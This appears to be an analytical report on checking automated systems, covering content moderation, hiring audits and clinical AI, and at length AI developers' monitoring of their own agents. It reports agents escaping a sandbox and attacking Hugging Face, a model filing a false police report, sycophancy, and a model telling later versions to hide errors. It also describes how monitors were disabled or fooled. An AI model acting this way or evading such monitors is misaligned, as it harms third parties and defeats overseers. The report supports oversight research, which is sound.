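By September the company was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that people made more nuanced decisions than software about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation, according to Tubefilter. Software remained useful for detection, and Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that it had first detected 95% of the videos YouTube removed. YouTube went back to having software find most suspicious videos and people make many of the decisions about whether they break a rule. Under the procedure in Google's *Transparency Report*, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision hears each appeal.

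### Platform figures under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to publish more of these numbers. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) counts the legal notices that people in the EU sent to its services in the first half of 2025. YouTube received 741,820 notices and processed 221,631, or 30%, with no human involvement. The share for Google Maps was 66%. These figures are not comparable with the removals of 2020, because the notices allege that something is illegal and more than half of YouTube's concerned copyright. Even so, full automation is now routine for large groups of cases.

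Across all platforms, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The reversal rate combines decisions by people and by software, so we can't tell from it which made more mistakes. A platform with a generous appeals process will also look worse than one that rejects most appeals.

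The European Commission explains that platforms must also publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Each platform scores itself, so the result depends on which cases it re-examines and who decides what counts as an error. The law also requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. Google notes in its reply to the second audit of its services that Ernst & Young was again the auditor. Keeping the same firm may save time, but it also gives the firm an interest in keeping the contract.

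Users can also take a dispute to an outside body. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Some of these rulings may reflect missing evidence more than a proven mistake, because an outside body often cannot see the disputed post. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received no content from YouTube in its first reporting period and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that the share of cases in which platforms supply content has since levelled off. Platforms still do not supply content for most account suspensions.

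### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Moderation software acts on users' posts. In April 2025, OpenAI used feedback from users to change the model itself, then reversed the change within days.

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. This feedback loop was partly automated, because users' ratings altered the model without anyone judging each one, but people still decided whether to release the result.

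Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it alone. Before the release, the combined model generally did well on automated tests that used stored questions, and users who received it in a small trial (an A/B test) seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model at length felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, but none of the release tests measured it.

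OpenAI decided that vague misgivings should not outweigh favourable numbers, and began the release on Thursday 24 April. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days after the release was complete. By Sunday they could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

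OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse. People often press thumbs-up when a model agrees with them. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it favored responses with the same fault that training had encouraged. The triage loop described earlier had the same weakness. The testers instead relied on their own reading of the model's responses.

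OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot estimate the testers' false alarm rate or tell whether experts detect such faults better than metrics do. The company also did not publish a test that separated the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. Its explanation is fairly candid, but it is an "early assessment" by the party that made the mistake.

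Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and publish fuller notes on each update. Monitoring after release worked quickly here, but sycophancy was conspicuous and affected many conversations. A rare fault, or one that users enjoy without complaint, could last much longer under the same monitoring.

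### Meta's Oversight Board

A committee can judge doubtful cases more carefully than an automated system trained on a reward signal, but it can review only a small number of them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts, and the Board began taking cases in 2020. Its members come from outside the company, and Meta funds it through a trust. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it may reject the Board's wider recommendations.

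In its annual report for 2022, the Board counted nearly 1.3 million appeals from users. It published 12 case decisions that year, about one for every 100,000 appeals, and overturned Meta in nine. In 2023 it published more than 50 decisions, helped by a shorter procedure for cases where Meta had already admitted a mistake. These decisions still cover a tiny share of Meta's moderation. In a December 2022 opinion, the Board noted that Meta made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, so even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes a day.

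Meta's Oversight Board chooses cases because they are difficult or important, so the rate at which it overturns Meta's decisions cannot serve as the company's error rate. An ordinary decision can take up to 90 days, by which time most posts have lost their audience, although the Board can rule on urgent cases within days.

The Oversight Board influences Meta mainly through recommendations that change how the company treats many posts at once. On the Board's advice, Meta began to warn some users that a post might break the rules and to let them delete it first. The Board reports that Meta sent such warnings about more than 100 million posts in 12 weeks of 2023, and that users deleted the post more than a fifth of the time. One recommendation thus affected far more posts than the Board could read. The deletions do not show how many of those posts broke a rule, because a nervous user may delete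 a harmless one.

Meta also decides when to consult the Board. In January 2025 the company loosened its rules on hateful content and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The Board had no power to block these changes. In April it complained that Meta had made them hastily and had published nothing about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights.

### Automating Meta's risk reviews

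For years, specialists at Meta assessed proposed features for privacy risks and other harms before the company could release them. Drawing on internal documents, Allyn and Bond reported for the US broadcaster NPR in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an immediate decision that lists the risks and the requirements it has to meet. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements.

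Meta said that this would streamline decisions, that it was automating only low-risk ones, and that people would still handle new and complex issues. This is a reasonable use of scarce experts. If most proposals are small changes to familiar features, a specialist who has to read them all has less time for the few that could do serious harm. People also get worse at finding faults when faults are rare.

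The outcome then depends on how the company separates low-risk proposals from the rest. The software relies on a description written by the product team, which wants to release its product. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He warned that self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises. An honest team may get a quick approval because it did not recognise a risk that a specialist would have asked about.

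Meta could test this with little effort by sending a random sample of automatically approved proposals to specialists who do not know the software's decision. The share they would have stopped would estimate how often the software misses a problem. No such figures are public for the old process or the new one, so outsiders cannot tell whether automation has made the reviews better or worse.

### New York City's hiring law

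New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, relies mainly on audits to regulate hiring software. Each year, an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must hire an independent auditor to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The employer must then publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

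Researchers who checked 267 employers found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The 253 employers that published no audit report did not necessarily break the law. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the law gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. An employer can conclude that its software doesn't "substantially assist" a decision and publish nothing, and job applicants can't easily tell whether that conclusion is honest.

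The published audits mostly showed results within the US employment regulator's rule of thumb for bias. The researchers suspected that employers were posting favourable audits and withholding others, because a report of bias could help someone sue. If so, the public record understates bias even though each report is accurate.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department found about 6% of them.

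That estimate assumes that the Comptroller's staff were right. The department did not agree to investigate all the potential violations, so nobody has established how many were false alarms. Its reviewers did not use the help available to them, which included the department's own enforcement workbook and the city's technology office. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, lists poor data, doubtful independence of auditors and missing publications among the problems that the Comptroller's staff identified. Some of these require technical judgement to assess, but checking whether a company has published the required page does not.

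The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested how complaints were handled by calling the city's information line with their own. Operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place and told one caller to complain to the employer. These calls were planted test cases, like those airports use, and they showed that a lack of complaints was poor evidence of compliance. The department still said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or set up a process for finding violations without them.

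The city has since put more resources into enforcement. In September 2026 the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The division may help the department interpret audits, but it will help less with employers that never publish one, unless the department also looks for them. The city has a similar problem with its own use of AI. It relies on agencies to declare which tools they use, which the Comptroller has criticised, according to City & State (2026).

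### The Epic sepsis model

The best outside check of a single model comes from a hospital. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that regularly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic itself reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and about 17% of those without it, so roughly one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

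A hospital deciding whether to buy such a model also needs to know how many patients it would find that the staff would otherwise have missed. Wong and colleagues counted 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. These patients made up 7% of the sepsis cases, while the model raised alarms in nearly 7,000 hospital stays.

Epic objected that the study had not allowed for the tuning hospitals do before using the model. Tuning the threshold would not change the AUC, though retraining the model on local records could. The gap may also come from differences in how each side defined sepsis and its starting time. If a developer counts sepsis as starting when treatment starts, a model can score well by detecting signs that doctors already suspect sepsis.

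*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that Epic's model ranked patients' sepsis risk well when predictions from the whole hospital stay were counted. On only the predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common early test for sepsis, it did about as well as chance. The model was probably using signs of the doctors' own judgement in the record. A developer could report the whole-stay result in good faith and still mislead a hospital, because an alarm is of little use to a doctor who has already ordered the test.

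One hospital's results may not hold elsewhere, and Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The study still shows the value of measuring a model where people use it. The Michigan team would not win a contract by reporting a good result, and it chose a definition of success closer to what a doctor needs.

### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how working with an AI model affected doctors, whereas Wong's team evaluated a model itself. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations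 from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

| Type of examination | Examinations | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall in unassisted examinations was statistically significant, and all 19 doctors were experienced. The researchers suggest that continuous exposure to the software had made the doctors less attentive when working without it. This would matter for any plan that keeps people as a backup for an automated system, since their skill might decline while the system works well.

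The study was observational, however, and the bottom row of the table fits that explanation poorly, because even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced. The software may have helped less than expected, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors may also have used the software more for some kinds of patient than others, and a busier schedule could have shortened the examinations. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of procedures. A trial that randomly assigned periods with and without AI, and then tested the doctors unassisted, would separate these possibilities much better.

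### Monitoring clinical AI in 2026

The hospitals that use such tools are still largely responsible for monitoring them. In the EU, the AI Act's main duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance in September 2025, asking hospitals to monitor their AI tools after installation.

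In a national survey for 2024, which the US health department's technology office published in 2025, about 70% of hospitals reported using predictive AI with their electronic records. Roughly four in five of those said they evaluated at least some of their models after installing them. The survey shows that monitoring has become common, but it relies on hospitals' own accounts. An evaluation could mean anything from a monthly comparison of predictions with diagnoses to a single meeting with the supplier, and the survey did not measure how many faults the evaluations found.

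Even in a careful hospital, acting on an alarm can change the outcome used to judge it, a problem that platforms mostly avoid. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the record will then show a false alarm. A model can therefore look less accurate as it saves more lives. Automatically retraining it on those records would train it not to flag the kinds of patients it had helped. To avoid this, the hospital has to record what staff did after each alarm or withhold alarms from some patients at random. Few ethics committees would readily allow alarms to be withheld when doctors already trust the tool.

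## AI developers' monitoring of their own agents, and outside checks of it

Wong's team could test Epic's sepsis model because their own hospital held the patients' records. When an AI developer uses its models inside the company, it holds all the records, and outsiders can check its monitoring only if it gives them access. Many of these models work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing and running code on the company's computers. Developers monitor them for *misaligned* behaviour, which includes deceiving people, cheating on tests and taking unauthorised actions.

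OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use language models to read records of what their agents do. A developer that finds something serious may have to stop training a model or delay its release, so it has some reason not to look too closely. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic let outside researchers test their monitoring, and we can now compare some of their own figures with an outsider's.

### OpenAI's figures from March 2026

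In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time. For each session, it received the whole conversation and the agent's actions and chain of thought. It read sessions after the agent had acted, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes.

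By then, the system had run for five months and reviewed tens of millions of sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the monitor. None triggered the highest-level alert, which OpenAI reserved for behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a plan of its own. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately.

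These results are encouraging, but they do not show the monitor's detection rate, meaning the share of scheming cases it would catch. When a monitor finds no cases, a standard statistical rule puts the expected number of detections below about three, with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the detection rate gives a limit on the number of actual cases. That limit is about six among the tens of millions of sessions if the monitor would catch half of all scheming, and about 300 if it would catch one case in 100.

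Matching employees' reports is a fairly easy test for the monitor, because employees mostly notice conspicuous behaviour. The attempts by OpenAI's own testers could be more informative, because the share that the monitor caught would be a detection rate, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of.

People outside OpenAI also asked why a model should be trusted to report on copies of itself. OpenAI's staff accepted the concern but preferred to use their strongest models as monitors. They said that most misbehaviour came from an excessive drive to finish the task, and that other models, including older ones, read the same sessions. Using several models should help if they make different mistakes. Self-attribution bias might still make a monitor lenient if a session appears as its own earlier turn.

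### What the monitors missed in July

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running in those evaluations. The 99.9% figure from March covered coding traffic, and evaluations ran on a separate system. *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, cites a journalist's report that OpenAI did not monitor that system by default.

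Mowshowitz estimates that the attack began on 11 July and that between 18 and 20 July OpenAI recognised that its own agents were involved. By then Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion by an unknown attacker. OpenAI staff had seen an early sign when an internal software service broke down from heavy use by about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages through it. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the breakdown led to a security investigation and that staff locked the service down without yet understanding the scale of what was happening. OpenAI later conceded that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

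No monitor was reading the traffic, so the monitor's detection rate was irrelevant. The breakdown still gave people an unplanned chance to find the problem, but the security investigation that followed uncovered only part of it.

OpenAI had found a related weakness in a different model. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff paused access after seeing failures that the existing pre-release tests had not covered. Before restoring access to a limited group, they built new tests and added monitoring of an agent's whole course of work. A reviewer who sees one step at a time can easily approve actions that would look alarming together.

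### OpenAI's layered system in October

On 29 October, OpenAI described a much larger monitoring system with four layers, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI both summarise:

- **Layer 0:** small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the numbers a model computes internally as it works. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms.
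- **Layer 1:** a language model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools.
- **Layer 2:** an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment.
- **Layer 3:** for sensitive work, software compares the session with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

The design addresses the burden of false alarms. Probes that take little compute run on everything they are connected to, and the investigator, which takes more compute, examines only what earlier layers have flagged. Later layers can dismiss a false alarm, but they cannot recover a case that an earlier layer has missed. If layers 1 and 2 each caught 90% of the serious cases they received, independently of each other, only 81% would be caught by both.

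OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the sessions that the probes do not flag, so that it can estimate how often the probes miss misbehaviour. If the sample produced three confirmed cases in a month, the probes probably missed about 60, or more if the later layers overlooked some cases in the sample. The sample cannot reveal a kind of misbehaviour that every layer misses. Layer 3 may help with that because it uses network logs, which neither the agent nor the model reading its session wrote.

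Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to layer 1, as do reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models. The layer 1 model reviews the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship when it published the system, the company says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools.

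OpenAI says that when it replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. Nobody independent has published a check of this claim. The engineers also knew what had happened when they built the monitors, so the replay doesn't show whether the monitors would catch an unfamiliar kind of incident. In the earlier experiments with planted targets, practice at finding one letter did not help people find another.

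A real escape in September is better evidence, because the engineers had not seen it in advance. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors detected the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. The monitors could still have a low detection rate, since OpenAI's account would not include escapes they missed.

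A person doesn't always see an alert that quickly. According to a comparison of the three developers in Diario TI (2026), alerts reach the responsible staff only in working hours, except during training of the most advanced models, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. A 40-hour working week covers about 24% of all hours, and 11 July was a Saturday. Staff may still read the flagged sessions later, which is enough for research into misbehaviour but may be too late to stop an attack. False alarms appear to be part of the reason for these limits on alerts.

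### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

The best outside evidence about OpenAI's monitoring covers the system before most of these changes. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that work on AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff. They assessed the system as it existed on or before 21 July and published a summary on 22 October.

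CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that between 75% and 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, meaning that the system was supposed to read it. Diario TI adds that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI should have monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If the same share was missing from all eligible traffic, the monitors read roughly 68% to 85% of the total. This is only a guess, because Codex may not be typical.

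These figures don't necessarily contradict the 99.9% that OpenAI reported in March. The March figure covered coding traffic alone, while the later range covers all agents that ran on stronger models. Coverage can also fall when staff adopt new models and tools that nobody has connected to the monitor. To calculate coverage, a company needs a complete list of the systems it runs, but a team that overlooks a system when connecting the monitor may overlook it again when making the list. An outside evaluator with access to the code can look for systems missing from the list.

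The two researchers also found several vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitors, and another could have delayed monitoring indefinitely. Two settings could switch monitoring off for new agents. Codex agents might also have been able to bypass restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. The researchers established that these failures were possible, but not that an agent had caused one.

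OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but neither has verified the patches. They or another outside team could do so by repeating the original tests, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment of its monitors by METR.

### Anthropic's review after the fact

According to Diario TI's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which describes the position as of 15 July, Anthropic's main monitoring system also checks agents after they have acted. Language models read transcripts of internal use and look for misbehaviour. These monitors are weaker than the models they check. A weaker model costs less to run on a large volume of text and may be less likely to share the stronger model's habits, but it may also fail to understand what the stronger model is doing. OpenAI chose its strongest models for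 the same job in March, and no published comparison shows which choice catches more misbehaviour.

A separate monitor scans training data for signs that a model gained rewards by cheating. Anthropic says it does not train its models against this monitor. If it did, a model could score better by hiding its cheating, an example of Goodhart's law.

Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use takes place where its monitors can read it, but it publishes no percentage. For part of the traffic, it reviews only a 0.2% sample, or one session in 500. By the earlier sampling formula, misbehaviour that occurs in 100 sessions of that traffic has about an 18% chance of appearing in the sample at all. Anthropic has raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic’s August 2026 risk report* (2026) points out that all the cybersecurity incidents behind the change happened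 in traffic sampled at the 0.2% rate.

Some AI use was not even sampled for review. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. According to rud.is, Anthropic did not log the AI use of the employee concerned or include it in its automated review. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a different safeguard, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

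Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents running on its most advanced models. The sampling rate and gaps described in the August report may therefore be out of date. After pausing higher-risk training environments for several weeks, Anthropic also built a classifier for them and modified it so that training would not reward models for evading it.

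A wider monitoring system can still be slow to find problems. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed four kinds of unintended action by its models in evaluations and internal use. One model had sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. Diario TI takes these dates from The Hacker News, a security news site. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which prevents the same harm even if nobody reads the transcripts quickly.

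### METR at Anthropic

METR has tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company and reviewed what Anthropic wrote about it. In February and March 2026, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks testing part of the monitoring by acting as an agent trying to avoid it. He found a setting that could greatly reduce the chance of monitors reading a session. A software bug had also left calls from one agent to another unreviewed, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Very basic manipulation also fooled the monitors.

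METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that its researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, but that they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming. Unlike a person, who can plan in private, current models do much of their planning in text that a monitor can see. METR therefore thinks that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models, and it did not conclude that Anthropic's agents could have done so. This argument gets weaker if models learn to plan without writing their plans down, or if monitors don't read all of their text.

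Anthropic showed METR an unredacted version of its March report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in some places. METR's October review covered the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. METR agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards. It pointed to human review that came days late, areas of reduced coverage, and simple ways to disable monitoring.

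The risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, so each improvement in the models reduces the margin of safety. If the safeguards were keeping the risk low, Anthropic could improve its models and expect the protection to last for a while.

### When the reasoning persuades the monitor

All three developers rely heavily on reading their models' chain of thought and warn that it may become less informative. OpenAI says that models such as GPT-6 Astra have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. Google DeepMind writes that reading the chain of thought will no longer be enough if models learn to conceal their aims. According to Mowshowitz, the August report disclosed that Anthropic had exposed chains of thought to grading pressure. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to produce it.

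An honest chain of thought can mislead a monitor too. Diario TI, citing METR's work, reports that in one incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions with access to the reasoning and about 50% without it. A likely explanation is that the monitor accepted the justification for the actions given in the reasoning. Recchia's participants similarly trusted a wrong answer more after reading about it.

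One incident cannot show how often the chain of thought leads a monitor to miss misbehaviour, and in other cases the chain of thought reveals it. A developer could score each session twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and escalate it if either score is high. This would catch more of both kinds of case but raise more false alarms, so the developer would have to pay for more review.

### Google DeepMind's prototype

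Google DeepMind published a plan for controlling its agents on 18 June 2026. The plan treats the agents as possible insider threats, like employees who could turn disloyal, and borrows from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. DeepMind proposes to judge its monitoring by coverage, detection and response time. If it published those measurements, readers could answer most of the questions that OpenAI's March figures left open.

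A prototype had reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents after the fact, according to Diario TI. DeepMind based a live monitor of an agent called Gemini Spark on that prototype. The company says most flagged events reflected a misunderstanding or an overeager agent rather than hostile intent. A DeepMind vice-president told *Fortune* that part of the plan was already in use, but the company has not said which part.

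No outside team has published a test of DeepMind's monitoring comparable to those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google did take part in a broader METR exercise in February and March 2026, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considered whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

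The three developers' figures cover different periods and kinds of traffic:

| Developer | Figure | Period | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 99.9% of internal coding traffic monitored | March 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | 75% to 94% of agent traffic from GPT-5.5-level models or above eligible for monitoring | System up to 21 July 2026 | METR and Redwood |
| OpenAI | About 10% of Codex traffic due for monitoring possibly unreviewed | May to July 2026 | METR and Redwood |
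| Anthropic | Some traffic sampled at 0.2% | Position on 15 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | About one million coding tasks read by a prototype | Reported in June 2026 | Google DeepMind |

Every figure in the table concerns coverage. Nobody has published a detection rate for any of these systems on a representative set of real or planted misbehaviour, so we cannot rank the three companies by how much their monitors would catch.

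### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic also uses an R&D Automation Index to measure how much of its own research and development its models do. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic defined the categories, selected the work and used its own models to rate it, so the index is a self-assessment by both the company and its models.

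The company's interests could push the number either way, since a high one may impress investors and customers but may also alarm regulators. The models might overrate their own contribution, as models do when they prefer their own writing. February's very low figure is some reassurance, because the index should have been above 1% that month if the raters had regularly credited Claude with work that people led. This reasoning holds only if Anthropic rated both months with the same model and the same instructions. If the rater changed, that could account for part of the rise.

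METR has twice reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk reports. For the February report, Anthropic gave METR a private supplement that included some results of internal monitoring for signs of faster AI research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR also had its own measurements of several Claude models, but it had not collected them for this purpose. METR's list of publications dates its review of the same section of the August report to 5 November.

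These reviews address whether automated research is dangerous, not whether the 26% figure is right. Outside raters could check the index by judging who led each piece in a random sample of the August work, without seeing Claude's ratings. They could check the trend by also rating some of February's work.

### Evaluators inside the company

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme, argued in September 2026 that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. It called for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. That month, Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators on those terms, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

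On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their tasks:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second study of the monitors planned |
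| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss after training |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

Apollo will send six people for four months to assess whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests bring it out, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether a monitor reading the models' reasoning would detect it. OpenAI had found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions telling later versions to hide errors and unwanted behaviour from users, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

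METR will choose its own priorities and experiments within the agreed access and can sample the training run's monitoring records, so it can look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. If it finds enough misbehaviour independently of those monitors, it could estimate what share of misbehaviour they detect.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because the assessors receive selected materials rather than the access an employee has. He reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI can withhold material for security or technical reasons, or to protect its intellectual property. Developers fear that evaluators working inside one company could carry its secrets to a rival. That fear is reasonable when the same few organisations evaluate several competitors, but a rule that lets developers withhold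 material for these reasons also lets them withhold it for less defensible ones.

### Who pays, and who approves the report

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. It therefore has no fee to lose by reporting a fault, but a developer could still decline to invite it back. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a form of company that can make a profit, in January 2026. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires anyone with a financial interest in an organisation to withdraw from evaluating it.

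Goodfire is less clearly an auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help with debugging may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less information than a published assessment would.

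OpenAI's control over what evaluators publish has varied during 2026:

| Exercise | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw chain of thought and answers to questions | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post |
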